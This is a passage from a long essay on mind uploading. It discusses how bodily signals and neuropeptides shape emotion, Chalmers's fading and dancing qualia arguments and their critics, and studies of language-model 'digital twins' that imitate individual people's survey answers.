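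Anxious behaviour in these mice therefore depended on both a fast heart and a risky situation, and the brain combined the two. This supports a moderate version of the old theory, in which the body strengthens an emotion but doesn't produce it alone. The researchers knew which mice had the protein, which can bias an experiment, but software tracked the animals in the chambers and the maze without using that information. They haven't established how the signal gets from the heart to the insula. They write of "anxiety-like behaviour" rather than anxiety because they measured what the mice did.

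The insula result is encouraging for uploading. If the heart affects emotion by changing activity in the brain, engineers can give the brain model the signals a heart would have sent, at the right moments, without building a heart. Rodriguez-Rozada, Frantz and Tovote (2023), in *Cardiac optogenetics*, emphasise that nerves also carry control signals from the brain to the heart. So a recording of someone's pulse wouldn't be enough, because the simulated heart would have to speed up when the upload became frightened.

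### Chemical signals outside the wiring

Inside the brain, too, a good deal of signalling bypasses the synapses. A neuron can release chemicals that drift through the tissue and act on any cell with a suitable receptor, including cells it has no synapse with. *Neuromodulators* such as dopamine and serotonin can act this way, and *neuropeptides* usually do. Signals sent this way tend to spread further and last longer than signals at a synapse. In many kinds of animals, neuropeptides help control feeding, sleep, arousal and reproduction. They are well suited to produce states that persist and affect many behaviours, as Anderson and Adolphs say emotions do.

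The best map of such signals comes from the worm *C. elegans*. *The Multilayer Connectome of Caenorhabditis elegans* (Bentley, Branicky and colleagues, 2016) mapped the worm's neuromodulators and some of its neuropeptides, and found that most of this signalling occurs outside the synaptic wiring. *The neuropeptidergic connectome of C. elegans* (Ripoll-Sánchez, Watteyne and colleagues, 2023) then produced a draft map of the neuropeptides across the whole nervous system.

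Ripoll-Sánchez and colleagues built their map from three kinds of data. They started with a laboratory screen of more than 55,000 possible peptide-receptor pairings and kept 92 pairs of genes whose products interact strongly. They then used records of gene activity to find which neurons make each peptide and which make its receptor. Finally, they used the worm's anatomy to rule out pairs of neurons that are too far apart. On their map, one neuron connects to another if it makes a peptide that the other can detect and the two are close enough.

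The map has two main versions because it is uncertain how close neurons must be to signal each other. The short-range version links only neurons whose fibres run in the same bundle. The mid-range version links neurons with fibres in the same region of the body, such as the head. Both versions show far denser connections than the wiring does.

| Network in the worm | Share of all possible connections |
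|---|---|
| Synapses | 2.5% |
| Monoamines (dopamine, serotonin and similar chemicals) | 2.4% |
| Neuropeptides, short-range | 34% |
| Neuropeptides, mid-range | 44% |

A network of 302 neurons has about 91,000 possible one-way connections. The synaptic network uses about 2,300 of them, and the short-range peptide network uses about 31,000. Only 5% of the peptide connections link neurons that also have a synapse between them, so a synaptic wiring diagram would miss nearly all of them.

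Some neurons that look isolated on the wiring diagram are well connected through peptides. Two neurons called CAN have no chemical synapses, but they exchange peptide signals with much of the nervous system. The neurons of the worm's pharynx, the muscular tube that pumps in food, form a nearly separate network on the wiring diagram, much like the nervous system of the human gut. On the peptide map, every type of pharyngeal neuron receives at least 90% of its connections from outside the pharynx. If peptides link the gut's nerves and the brain in this way in people, a map of synapses would be a poor guide to how hunger and digestion affect the mind.

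The map shows possible signals, not observed ones. A neuron may make a peptide but rarely release it, and the map doesn't show what a signal does to the cell that receives it. So having about 14 times as many connections as the synaptic network doesn't make the peptide network 14 times as important. On the other hand, the map's strict thresholds probably excluded some real connections.

Peptide signaling may not be much simpler in worms than in people. The worm has about 150 genes for known or likely peptide receptors, roughly as many as a human has. In mice, most neurons in the cortex make several neuropeptides and several receptors for them. Doctors already prescribe drugs that act on these signals, such as sleeping pills that block the peptide orexin.

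### What a wiring diagram would miss

The worm also shows the limits of a wiring diagram. Researchers have had one for decades, but Emmons (2024), in *Comprehensive analysis of the C. elegans connectome reveals novel circuits and functions*, writes that the circuits behind the worm's behaviour are still incompletely described and the functions of many of its neurons remain unknown.

Most brain models omit neuromodulation. Zanichelli and colleagues report that measuring neuromodulators and neuropeptides across a whole brain is even harder than recording its electrical activity, and they don't think anyone knows how much the omission matters. Experts disagree about whether a faithful emulation needs only neurons and synapses, or also hormones, neuropeptides, the supporting cells called glia, or even individual molecules. They also disagree about whether it must include the whole body or could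 be limited to the brain, or even one brain region. Zanichelli and colleagues regard these as questions for experiment, and recommend collecting every kind of data from worms, young zebrafish and flies to find out which details a model can omit.

Suppose technicians preserve Carol's brain and map every synapse in it. Their diagram would show which neurons in her reward system and insula are connected. It would not show how strong her synapses are, which neuropeptides each cell makes, which receptors it has or how it responds to hormones. These lasting features of her brain help determine what she craves and how easily she is frightened. Technicians could recover some of them from the preserved tissue. Zanichelli and colleagues describe expansion microscopy, which swells the tissue so that an ordinary light microscope can show its synapses, and keeps chemical labels that mark particular molecules.

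The upload would also lack some things because they were never in Carol's brain. Her blood sodium, stomach fullness and heart rate changed from hour to hour, and the upload would have to get these signals from a real or simulated body. The builders wouldn't need to recover the exact values from the day she died, because those hourly changes didn't make her a different person. But they would have to decide what kind of body to give the upload, which would affect what it wanted. If its sodium level never fell, it would never crave salt. If it never got hungry, food might lose most of its appeal.

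The effect on an upload's fears is harder to predict. An upload with a steady resting pulse might face danger more calmly than Carol did, because its heart would never race and add to its alarm. But silencing the insula calmed only the mice whose hearts the researchers had sped up, so a steady pulse might make little difference to ordinary fear.

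## Whether the same organisation guarantees the same feelings

Suppose the builders recover the strength of every synapse in Carol's brain, work out which neuropeptides each cell makes, and give the upload a simulated body whose sodium can fall and whose heart can race. Each part of her brain now has a silicon counterpart, and these affect one another exactly as the originals did, so only the material has changed. The best-known argument that her love and fear would still feel the same comes from Chalmers, who imagines replacing a brain's neurons one at a time.

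### The principle of organisational invariance

Chalmers (1995) argues in *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia* that two systems with the same fine-grained functional organisation have exactly the same kind of experiences. A system's functional organisation is the pattern of cause and effect among its components. A description of it includes the components, the states each can be in, and the rules that determine what each does next, given the states of the others and any outside input. The rules also cover the system's outputs. The description leaves out what the components are made of.

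A very small system might have two switches, A and B, that swap states at each tick of a clock. If A starts on and B starts off, after one tick A is off and B is on, and after two ticks they are back where they started. Two transistors or two people holding flags could follow this rule.

The description has to be detailed enough to determine everything the system would do, including in situations that never arise. Chalmers thinks describing every neuron in a brain is probably enough, and a coarser description might be too. If other cells affect how the system works, they also count as components. The two systems must also be in corresponding states at the time, since a sleeping twin doesn't share his waking brother's experiences.

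Chalmers grants that people can imagine a silicon duplicate that feels nothing, just as they can imagine a world without relativity, but he claims that the laws of nature don't allow such a duplicate. He argues that anyone who denies that the same organisation guarantees the same feelings has to accept something very hard to believe, though he doesn't offer a proof.

### Fading experience

Suppose that a silicon duplicate of Chalmers, which he calls Robot, feels nothing. Surgeons could turn Chalmers into Robot by replacing his neurons one at a time with chips that do the same job. Neighbouring chips can exchange digital signals directly, so only the chips at the edge of the replaced region need to handle chemical signals. By the end no neurons remain, but the organisation has never changed, so the patient has behaved normally throughout.

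If Robot feels nothing, Chalmers's experience must have disappeared during the replacement. It might have vanished all at once, when the surgeons replaced one particular neuron. Then they could make his whole field of experience blink on and off by switching back and forth between that neuron and its chip. They could also replace the neuron in smaller pieces, until replacing just a few molecules would end his experience. Chalmers knows of no other law of nature with a jump like that.

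The alternative is that experience fades. Chalmers imagines Joe, a patient halfway through the series, watching a basketball game. Joe sees tepid pink where Chalmers would see bright red uniforms, hears the roar of the crowd as a distant rumble, and feels only a twinge where Chalmers would feel a throbbing headache. Yet he raves about the bright uniforms and complains about the noise, and he believes what he is saying. Joe is conscious, attentive and rational, but wrong about nearly everything he feels. Chalmers thinks it much more likely that Joe's experience never faded. In that case there is no reason to think it disappears later in the series, and Robot is conscious too.

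Experience fades in ordinary life, for example when someone falls asleep, but a drowsy person's behaviour and judgement change as well. Some blind people with brain damage insist that they can see. Chalmers replies that their reasoning is impaired, while Joe, the person in his thought experiment whose neurons are gradually replaced with silicon chips, still reasons normally.

The American philosopher John Searle suggested that the patient might know what was happening but be unable to say so. When asked what he can see, he tries to shout that he is going blind, but hears his own voice calmly describe a red object. Chalmers objects that nothing in Joe's head could be having this horrified thought. Joe's remaining neurons are behaving exactly as they would if he were enjoying the game, and Searle presumably wouldn't attribute the thought to the chips.

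### Grief that fades while the words stay the same

Chalmers's examples are colours, sounds and a headache. Grief is a harder case because it involves much more than a sensation. Suppose Carol's brother has died. She remembers him in detail, rings his widow every Sunday, and tells her friends she can hardly bear it. Surgeons then gradually replace her neurons with silicon. If silicon feels nothing and her grief fades in step with the replacement, its intensity falls from 10 to 5 by the halfway point and to 1 when a tenth of her neurons remain. Throughout, she still rings his widow every Sunday and tells her friends she can hardly bear it.

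Carol's unchanged memory and concern aren't good evidence that she still feels the grief. Ten years after a death, people often remember just as much and care just as much for the family, but no longer feel the same pain. They can usually tell, and they say so. Carol couldn't tell if her pain had gone, because her organisation is the same as before, and so is the private judgement of how bad she feels that the argument depends on.

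People sometimes misjudge their emotions. A man may shout that he isn't angry, and someone in shock after a death may mistake her numbness for calm. Such mistakes are much more common than mistakes about whether a shirt looks bright red, so Chalmers's assumption that rational people judge their experiences correctly is weaker for grief than for colour. But the angry man can discover his mistake when a friend points out that he is shouting, whereas Carol could examine her feelings for as long as she liked without discovering that the worst of her grief had gone. That is hard to believe of intense grief, though easier to believe of a faint sadness she rarely thinks about.

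### Dancing experience

The fading argument can't show that an upload's feelings are the *same* as the original's. Suppose red things gradually come to look blue to the patient as the replacement goes on. He might still see vivid colours and tell them apart at every stage, so he wouldn't be badly wrong about his experience. Chalmers therefore uses another argument for this case.

Chalmers supposes that a patient's experience changes from red to blue as surgeons replace the brain, and considers the stages at which they have replaced 10% of it, 20%, and so on. Red and blue are so different that the patient couldn't get from one to the other in ten steps too small to notice. If the two experiences are 10 units apart, at least one of the ten steps must cover a unit or more. So the patient must have noticeably different experiences at two neighbouring stages, even though only a tenth of the brain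 differs between them.

Surgeons now take a patient at the earlier of these stages and install the chips from the later stage as a backup circuit. A switch connects either the neurons or the chips to the rest of his brain. He looks at an apple while they flip the switch back and forth, and the colour he sees "dances" between red and blue. But the chips do exactly what the neurons would have done, so the rest of his brain carries on as usual, and he doesn't flinch or feel puzzled. Carol wouldn't either if the switch turned her grief into a feeling no human has ever had, and back again, in the middle of a sentence about her brother.

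Chalmers finds this even less believable than the case of Joe. He adds that if it were possible, it might be happening to everyone now, because the molecules in a living brain constantly change while the cells keep doing the same jobs.

The experiment is possible in principle, but Chalmers sees no point in doing it, because the patient is bound to report that nothing changed. He thinks such reports would be hard to dispute seriously. In his later work on uploading, he predicts that once people have partially uploaded friends and relatives who behave normally, most will believe that partial uploads are conscious. This prediction is probably right, but the friends and relatives would behave normally whether or not they felt anything, so their behaviour is weak evidence about what they feel.

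Chalmers lists several gaps in the argument. If each of the ten steps is too small to notice, the patient can end up with slightly different experiences and never detect the change. Chalmers replies that colour experience may depend on a small area of the brain, which surgeons could replace in one step. That reply works less well for grief, which probably draws on a larger part of the brain. Switching half the brain at once wouldn't solve the problem, because the result might be a new person who couldn't compare the new experiences with the old ones. Feelings outside the patient's attention might also change. Chalmers considers it absurd that they would change back whenever the patient attended to them, but people often don't attend to their moods. So even if the argument works, it leaves room for small changes in Carol's emotions.

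Mogensen (2025), in *How to resist the Fading Qualia Argument*, reports that Chalmers once thought the dancing argument was stronger than the fading argument but has since changed his mind. van Heuveln, Dietrich and Oshima, in *Let's Dance!*, argue that the dancing argument equivocates. These doubts matter for uploading because the fading argument covers only the loss of feeling. If the dancing argument fails, Carol's upload might be fully conscious and still not feel grief as she did.

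### Could pleasure and pain change places?

Philosophers' usual example of swapped experiences is colour, and real cases may exist. In a January 2026 podcast interview with the physicist Sean Carroll, Block described *pseudonormal* colour vision. Two types of cell in the eye distinguish red from green, each with its own pigment. One inherited defect puts the first pigment in both types of cell, and another puts the second pigment in both. Either defect alone makes it hard to tell red from green, but someone with both would have the pigments swapped and could tell the colours apart about as well as anyone. Calculations suggest that such people exist. If some untested assumptions about the wiring behind the eye are correct, red things look to them the way green things look to everyone else.

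This wouldn't refute Chalmers, since red light sends different signals into a pseudonormal brain than into a normal one. But it shows why swapped colours are easy to imagine. Red and green play similar roles in a person's life, and traffic lights, for example, could have used them the other way round.

In the inversion of pain and pleasure described earlier, an upload feels pleasure as it pulls its hand from a flame. It is hard to say what could be pleasant about this, because pleasure and pain normally have opposite effects on behaviour. Some philosophers think that part of enjoying a sensation is wanting it to continue. If they are right, the inversion is a contradiction, because the upload wants the sensation to stop. If pleasantness is simply a felt quality, the inversion can at least be described without contradiction.

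People sometimes want things they don't enjoy, as with the heroin users who worked hard for doses of morphine they had rated as worthless. But the difference showed in their ratings. Swapping feelings without any change in behaviour would require reversing the enjoyment while leaving every rating, grimace and memory the same.

The fading argument also counts against swapping pleasure and pain, though not against swapping red and blue. Suppose a burn feels like −8, where negative numbers are unpleasant, and the swap turns it into +8. If the feeling changes evenly over ten steps, it rises by 1.6 each time and reaches 0 at the halfway point. There the patient screams and sincerely says she is in agony, but she feels nothing unpleasant. She is as badly wrong about her experience as Joe was about his. Perhaps the pain shrinks while a separate pleasure grows, so that halfway through she feels some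 of each, but she would still be wrong to call it pure agony.

The psychologist William James gave an evolutionary reason for doubting such swaps. If pleasure and pain had no effect on behaviour, it would be a remarkable coincidence that burns hurt and food tastes good. This is a good reason to think that pain helps drive people away from flames, but a weaker reason to think that the same must be true of an upload, because something else might cause the same behaviour there, as Block's hydraulic and electronic computers showed.

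### Do the arguments assume what they set out to prove?

Chalmers says nothing is wrong with Joe, because his brain is organised like a healthy one. According to Mogensen, Block objected in 2023 that this begs the question, because if Joe's introspection is wrong about everything, something is wrong with him, even if it doesn't show up in his organisation. Mogensen has some sympathy with this objection, but he agrees that Joe's case is bizarre and expects someone could repair Chalmers's argument.

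Anyone who doubts that silicon can feel already rejects Robot's reports of feeling, and needs a reason to trust the same reports from Joe, who is half silicon. Chalmers's reason is that conscious, rational beings can generally tell what they are experiencing. But all the evidence for this comes from ordinary brains, where a large change in experience comes with a change in organisation. Nobody has observed a case in which the material changed and the organisation didn't, so the rule might not hold in such a case.

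Özkural (2018), in *What Is It Like to Be a Brain Simulation?*, suggests how uploading could change feelings without the upload noticing. He thinks a simulated brain would probably have experiences, but with a different "texture", as a digital copy of a film stores the same pictures in a different medium. To notice the difference, the upload would have to compare its present experience with its memory of how things used to feel. But it would replay its memories in the new medium too, so the two would match, and it would sincerely report that nothing had changed.

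Chalmers can answer, using his point about molecules, that if people can't tell when their feelings change, they have no reason to trust that their feelings were the same a minute ago. A critic could reply that replacing a few molecules in a living cell is a much smaller change than replacing the cell with a chip. Chalmers sees no principled reason why the larger change should affect feelings if the smaller one doesn't. The critic needs to supply that reason, but the lack of one so far doesn't prove Chalmers right. His arguments make it more plausible that the same organisation brings the same feelings, but fall well short of guaranteeing it.

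### A stage with no definite answer

Mogensen tries to resist the fading argument while keeping Chalmers's assumption about introspection. Suppose that a conscious experience is a pattern of activity across the brain, and that only brain tissue can have such experiences. As surgeons replace Carol's neurons, her pattern of grief stays the same rather than turning into the pattern for a fainter grief, but it becomes less and less clear whether the pattern still counts as brain activity.

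Mogensen compares this to a bronze statue of Aristotle whose owners replace the bronze with gold, a tiny piece at a time. At some point there is no definite answer to whether it is still a bronze of Aristotle, but it is never a bronze of anyone else. Similarly, halfway through Carol's replacement there may be no definite answer to whether she feels her original grief, but she definitely doesn't feel a weaker one. So Carol is never definitely both conscious and mistaken about her grief.

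Mogensen also has an answer for some philosophers who think that even vague words have an exact cut-off, which nobody can find. He imagines writing "Teru is wearing brightly colored yellow socks" repeatedly, pressing more lightly each time. The writing gets fainter, but the socks it describes stay just as bright until there is no longer a sentence on the page. Carol's grief might likewise stay just as intense until it suddenly stops.

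Mogensen's reply also depends on *holism*, the view that the parts of an experience are conscious only because they belong to a conscious whole. Suppose that the surgeons first replace only the parts of Carol's brain involved in grief. If each part of an experience has its own separate basis, she would be fully conscious and feel no grief but insist that she did, which is the kind of mistake Mogensen wants to avoid. Chalmers also accepts a form of holism. Some biological theorists reject it because they think that local activity at the back of the brain is enough for visual experience. But such activity might never reach the processes that produce reports, so on their view people can be wrong about their experiences anyway, which is a separate problem for the fading argument.

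Mogensen has found a weakness in the fading qualia argument, but his objection assumes that consciousness has borderline cases, which Chalmers and many others deny. It also helps only those who think that a silicon system would feel nothing, so anyone who thinks it would feel something different still has to answer Chalmers's dancing qualia argument.

### Can a chip do everything a neuron does?

The replacement story also assumes that a chip can do a neuron's job. Cao (2022), in *Multiple realizability and the spirit of functionalism*, argues that this is much less likely than philosophers have supposed. Besides firing, neurons release nitric oxide, a gas that spreads through the surrounding tissue. They also respond to ATP, the molecule that supplies cells with energy, so their signalling is linked to their metabolism. A single branch of a neuron can fire on its own. Astrocytes, which are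 cells that support neurons, help control some of a fruit fly's behaviour. Neurons also change as they work, which affects how they respond later.

A replacement chip would have to reproduce all of these effects that matter, at the right speed. That might take an enormous amount of computing, since simulating even a fraction of a millisecond of one interaction between two proteins takes a huge amount. Cao points out that a brain's greyish-pink colour isn't part of how it works, yet probably no set of green materials could do everything a brain does. The same may be true of silicon.

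Cao notes that this doesn't contradict organisational invariance, which applies only if two systems have the same organisation. Chalmers also says that if silicon can't reproduce what a neural system does, no silicon duplicate is possible and the principle doesn't apply to silicon. Cao and Chalmers could both be right. In that case, Carol's upload would have only roughly the same organisation as her brain, and Chalmers's principle wouldn't guarantee that it had the same feelings.

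A rough match might still preserve Carol's feelings. No brain does exactly the same thing twice, and her feelings survive many changes in her cells. In her notes, Cao quotes the philosopher Mazviita Chirimuuta, who writes that living systems keep working in the same way despite constant disturbances. If an emulation's errors were no larger than the brain's normal variation, they probably wouldn't change Carol's feelings much. Nobody has shown that an emulation could be that accurate, or which details it could safely leave out.

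### The recent case for biology

Block doubts the principle for a different reason. *Does consciousness require biology?*, a blog post about his 2025 paper "Can Only Meat Machines Be Conscious?", explains that he distinguishes the brain's computations from the *subcomputational* processes that carry them out. A chip could perform a neuron's computation without the electrochemical processes underneath, and Block thinks those processes may be necessary for consciousness. He answers the objection that they are computations too by saying that anyone who keeps looking at lower levels will eventually reach something that isn't a computation.

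Carroll used to lean towards the view that only the computation matters, but he says Block's work is helping to change his mind. According to Carroll, Block would accept that chemical reactions different from ours could support consciousness if they played the same sort of physiological role. Block presents his view as a possibility that researchers have neglected, and it is hard to dismiss as a possibility. But Block has not yet identified a process below the level of computation that makes the difference between feeling and not feeling.

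In *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, the British neuroscientist Anil Seth doubts that computation is enough for consciousness, which he links to being a living organism. He won the 2025 Berggruen essay prize for a related essay (Gardels, 2026, *Only What Is Alive Can Be Conscious*). If Seth is right, desire and emotion may be especially hard to upload, because states such as thirst and salt hunger exist to keep a body alive, and an upload would have only a simulated body, which can't die of thirst.

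Chalmers's general answer to this kind of objection is that a simulation reproduces a thing if being that thing is a matter of organisation. A simulated computer is therefore a real computer, although a simulated rainstorm isn't wet. He and Seth disagree about whether simulated thirst is more like the computer or the rainstorm.

Others deny that the brain's computations can be separated from the material that performs them. The abstract of a keynote at ESPP (2026), the conference of the European Society for Philosophy and Psychology, defends this view for conscious living things on the grounds that brains save energy by computing in ways that depend on their particular material. Neuroscience News' *Consciousness May Require a New Kind of Computation* describes a similar theory, in which the brain's discrete signals and its continuous physical processes are too closely linked for an abstract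 algorithm to capture. The argument from energy seems weak. Saving energy may explain why evolution produced brains like ours, but a less efficient machine could still have the same organisation.

Some biological theorists think that computers will never match what conscious animals can do. In *Do Computers Have the Wrong "Substrate" for Consciousness?*, Schwitzgebel says they need to name an ability that consciousness requires and show that computers can't have it. But ordinary computers are fast enough to imitate continuous and parallel processes quite well, and most of the abilities in leading scientific theories look achievable. Other biological theorists think that a computer could match a conscious animal in all the ways psychologists care about and still feel nothing. Schwitzgebel says they have to explain why consciousness makes so little difference to what a creature can do.

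Biological theorists also have to consider aliens. Schwitzgebel thinks intelligent life has probably evolved elsewhere with a different chemistry, and that it would be arrogant to assume that only creatures made like us are conscious. Once biological theorists accept that some unfamiliar materials can support consciousness, they need a reason to exclude silicon. Seth may not have given one yet. A reader of Schwitzgebel's essay remarks that Seth emphasises *autopoiesis*, the way living things continually produce their own parts, without saying exactly why it would matter psychologically. In *AI and Consciousness* (2026), Schwitzgebel still allows that consciousness might need some biological process that machines lack, and he expects better arguments for this as machines come to seem more conscious.

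### Integrated information

Integrated information theory, which the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi has developed since 2004, rejects organisational invariance but does not hold that consciousness requires biology. It identifies an experience with the way the physical parts of a system act on one another. Its measure, Φ (phi), is how much more the whole system determines its own past and future states than its parts would separately. If signals pass through a system only from input to output, Φ is zero, however intelligently the system behaves.

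The two switches from earlier show how an upload could reproduce a system's states without its direct causal connections. If one wire runs from A to B and another from B to A, each switch acts directly on the other. Cutting either wire changes what the pair does, so the pair is integrated. A computer can produce the same sequence of states using two memory cells that don't act directly on each other. The cells store the states of A and B, and at each tick the processor reads both and writes each value into the other cell.

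For Chalmers, the program has the same organisation as the wired switches. Tononi and his colleagues look instead at the computer's physical circuits, which are the same whether it is running two switches or Carol's whole brain. On their view, an emulation of Carol on an ordinary computer could say everything she would say and have almost no experience, or none. A chip with one physical unit for each neuron, wired together as her neurons were, might have much more. So on this theory silicon can be conscious, but whether an emulation is conscious depends on the hardware that runs it.

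Chalmers's argument applies here too, because it includes a change much like moving from a wired chip to an ordinary processor. He imagines replacing each neuron with a tiny person who does its job, then letting these people take over one another's jobs until a single clerk does all the work with written records. If integrated information theory is correct, Carol's experience must fade or vanish somewhere in this series while she goes on describing it. Defenders of the theory accept this because they don't treat reports of experience as reliable when the hardware is unfamiliar.

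The computer scientist Scott Aaronson argued in 2014 that, under integrated information theory, large, regular arrays of simple logic gates that do nothing intelligent could have a higher Φ than a human brain. Tononi accepted that such arrays would be conscious. Many people would see this as a reason to doubt the theory, but unless they can rule it out, the choice of computer might matter to Carol as much as the accuracy of the emulation.

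### What happens when the organisation changes

Unlike the cases discussed so far, a radical reconstruction falls outside Chalmers's principle, because it behaves like Carol's mind but works in a different way. Searle also suggested that silicon implants might slowly paralyse the patient. Chalmers answered that his principle "does not even come into play" if a silicon system doesn't duplicate the original organisation.

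The replacement argument doesn't carry over to machines that get the same answers by different methods, such as a calculator that uses long multiplication and one that uses repeated addition. An engineer can replace the first calculator's transistors with gears one by one, and it will use long multiplication at every stage. No such series of replacements leads from long multiplication to repeated addition, because no part of the repeated-addition calculator multiplies by the tens, and a machine with half the parts of each would probably give wrong answers.

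But the engineer could replace larger blocks. Suppose one region of Carol's brain takes in signals from her left hand and sends two messages to the rest, "about 20 degrees" and "feels chilly". The engineer replaces it with a device that works out the same messages by a different method. The rest of her brain receives the same messages as before, so she notices no change. If people always notice large changes in their experience, the water must still feel chilly to her, even though the algorithm that produces the sensation has changed. On this reasoning, the dancing argument would prove more than Chalmers claims, because the details inside a block wouldn't matter as long as it sent the same outputs in response to the same inputs.

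This offers only limited comfort to people who expect to be reconstructed. If the block includes the processes by which Carol notices her sensations, her failure to notice a change is no longer evidence that nothing changed. The problem gets worse as the blocks get larger. When one block is the whole brain, its replacement could be as crude as a table of stored answers, and nothing is left outside it to notice a change. Builders who work from Carol's letters and recordings also don't know how her brain divides into blocks or what messages pass between them, so they couldn't copy those messages on purpose.

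Chalmers's principle that the same organisation brings the same feelings doesn't support torekp's pessimism about reconstruction either. Under that principle, a different organisation might still bring the same feelings, just as different recipes might produce identical cakes even if identical recipes always do.

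## Rebuilding a person from behaviour

Torekp predicted, in an exchange under the third post in May 2015, that machines would imitate particular people before anyone could emulate a brain. Torekp thought emulating brains was not the easiest way to build a generally intelligent machine, so such machines would probably arrive while emulation was still far off. They would soon become more capable than people and could then imitate a particular individual. For a while, anyone who wanted to be uploaded would have to choose between an imitation and a long wait.

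Another commenter replied that "uploading" almost always means whole brain emulation and pointed out that Sandberg and Bostrom's roadmap treats the two as the same thing. The commenter agreed that AI might come first but doubted it would offer another route, because nobody could feasibly translate a human mind into the AI's architecture. Torekp answered that the prediction was about uploading "suitably loosely defined". The commenter is probably right about how people use the word, but the problem remains, because Torekp's machine only has to behave as Carol would, not translate her mind. A family that had her letters but no preserved brain couldn't have her emulated anyway.

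### What a diary leaves out

The diary-trained language model mentioned earlier is an example from Zanichelli and colleagues. A language model is a program that learns to predict text, and this one learns the diary's statistical patterns well enough to reproduce the author's style and opinions convincingly. If asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it would probably invent one, whereas an emulation would retrieve the actual memory or report that there wasn't one.

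One obstacle to rebuilding a person from a diary is that it contains far less information than it would take to specify the state of the writer's brain. If Carol writes 500 words a day for 60 years, she produces about 11 million words, or roughly 66 megabytes at six bytes a word. A map of every synapse in her brain would take at least 2 zettabytes. Most of that would be image data that isn't distinctive to Carol, but if even a billionth of it described what sets her apart from other people, that would be 2 terabytes, about 30,000 times as much as the diary.

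Besides the diary, the builders can use what a language model has learned from the writing of millions of other people. If Carol writes that she couldn't eat after her brother's funeral, the model can fill in much of what usually goes with grief, but Carol's grief may be unusual. A diary also reveals little about how its author arrived at what she wrote. If Carol notes that the lake was about 20 degrees, the entry doesn't show which hand she tested it with.

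### Interviews with a thousand people

In *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) used interviews instead of diaries. They recruited 1,052 Americans chosen to represent the country, and an AI interviewer talked to each of them for about two hours about their life stories and their views on current issues. The transcripts averaged about 6,500 words. The researchers then put each person's whole transcript into a language model's prompt and told the model to answer as that person.

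The participants and their imitations then took the same tests, which included 177 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes. The participants took the tests again two weeks later, because people don't always give the same answer twice. The imitations matched the participants' survey answers 68.85% of the time, and the participants repeated their own answers 81.25% of the time. Dividing the first figure by the second gives 0.85, the paper's headline result. Imitations given only a person's age, gender, race and political ideology scored 0.71, so those four facts were enough for most of the score, and two hours of conversation added 0.14.

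Park and colleagues have since rerun the simulations with a much newer model, Claude Opus 5.5. In a comparison of 200 participants, the model's answers matched the participants' 73% of the time when it had the interview and other survey answers, and 61% of the time when it had only demographic facts. Participants repeated their own answers 80% of the time.

The richer information didn't help with five economic games, in which participants made choices for real money. On a scale from 0 to 1, the simulations with the most information missed a person's choice by 0.29 on average. Predicting the average choice for everyone would have missed by 0.28, and participants' own choices shifted by 0.21 between sessions. Park and colleagues suggest that an interview may capture the values people express but not how those values turn into behaviour when money or reputation is at stake.

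The interviews contain explicit answers to about one survey question in ten, and give the model a basis for inferring the answers to about four in ten. For example, if someone mentions being a full-time student, the model infers that she probably has no supervisor at work. The student doesn't need to infer this, because she knows whether she has a job. She and the model reach the same answer by different algorithms, which is the kind of difference torekp worries about, though in this case nobody's feelings depend on it.

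### Digital twins

Companies already sell such imitations, which they and researchers call "digital twins". In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) tested them on material that was new to both the people and the model. They invited 1,784 people who had already answered more than 500 questions to take part in 19 new studies on subjects such as politics, privacy and hiring by algorithm. A language model, usually GPT-4.1, received each person's earlier answers and then took the same studies in that person's place.

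Accuracy was 1 minus the average gap between a person's answer and their twin's, as a share of the scale. If a person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin answers 6, the gap is one sixth of the scale and the accuracy is 0.833. A second measure, correlation, shows whether people who gave higher answers also had twins that gave higher answers. The results were averages over up to 164 outcomes.

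| What the model knew about the person | Accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| No model, random answers | 0.629 | 0.00 |
| Nothing | 0.734 | 0.08 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.15 |
| Answers to over 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.20 |

Adding the detailed answers to the demographic facts made no significant difference to accuracy. It improved the correlation, but only to about the level found between height and intelligence. The twins' answers were also closer to those of a model given no information about anyone than to those of the people they were meant to imitate.

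Switching to other models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, didn't improve the overall results. The records seem to be part of the problem. When Peng and colleagues gave the same 500 answers to a conventional prediction program, and trained it on how up to 650 other participants had responded, its correlation stayed below 0.29. This suggests that 500 answers contain fairly little about how someone will react to something new, though another method might extract more.

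The rerun by Park and colleagues looks better on this point. Given an interview and survey answers, their simulations agreed with the person more often (73%) than with a simulation of no particular person (64%). The two results are compatible because Park and colleagues used a newer model and gave it earlier survey answers that were fairly similar in kind to the ones it had to predict.

Zhang and Ma (2026), in *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, tested several other language models and again found good average accuracy but poor individual predictions. Accuracy over 17 tasks ranged from 67.8% to 72.0%, but correlations on single questions were mostly below 0.30, and on about half the tasks they were no better than chance. The twins also chose more sensibly than people do. One scenario uses a vaccine decision to test whether people would rather risk harm by doing nothing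 than by acting. Roughly 45% of people typically refuse the vaccine, but Zhang and Ma list refusal rates of 0.2% to 9.4% for five models.

### Did anyone measure emotion or motivation?

These researchers compared what people said or chose with what a model produced. None of them measured what an emotion or desire felt like, and only a few of their questions were about emotion.

Peng and colleagues asked people in their studies how much they felt a lack of control. On this question, the 500 answers raised the correlation from 0.11 to 0.56, but accuracy rose only from 0.892 to 0.907. To explain this, they give the example of two people of similar background who rate their lack of control at 2 and 4 out of 7. A model with only demographic facts might predict 3 for both. A model with the full records might predict 3 and 5, which puts the two people in the right order but is still one point off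 for each. Peng and colleagues conclude that digital twins can rank people by how they feel and still fail to capture their subjective experience.

In the 2024 interview study's experiment on how fairness affects people's emotional responses, the effect was 0.40 standard deviations in the participants and 1.48 in their imitations. Zhang and Ma found that answers to different questions on personality questionnaires were related to each other slightly differently in the twins than in people. These differences recurred most often in openness and in neuroticism, the tendency to feel anxious or low. A model may therefore correctly predict that unfairness upsets people or that anxious people worry, and still get the strength or pattern of these reactions wrong.

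The closest test of motivation is *Personalized Prediction of Perceived Message Effectiveness* (2026), in which a model predicts how someone will rate messages about quitting and coping. The model receives facts about the person and up to seven of their earlier ratings, with instructions to compare the new message with the old ones. A person may rate a message highly because it strengthens their wish to quit, but the model can predict that rating from the person's high rating of a similar message, without having any such wish itself.

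### A machine that looks up its answers

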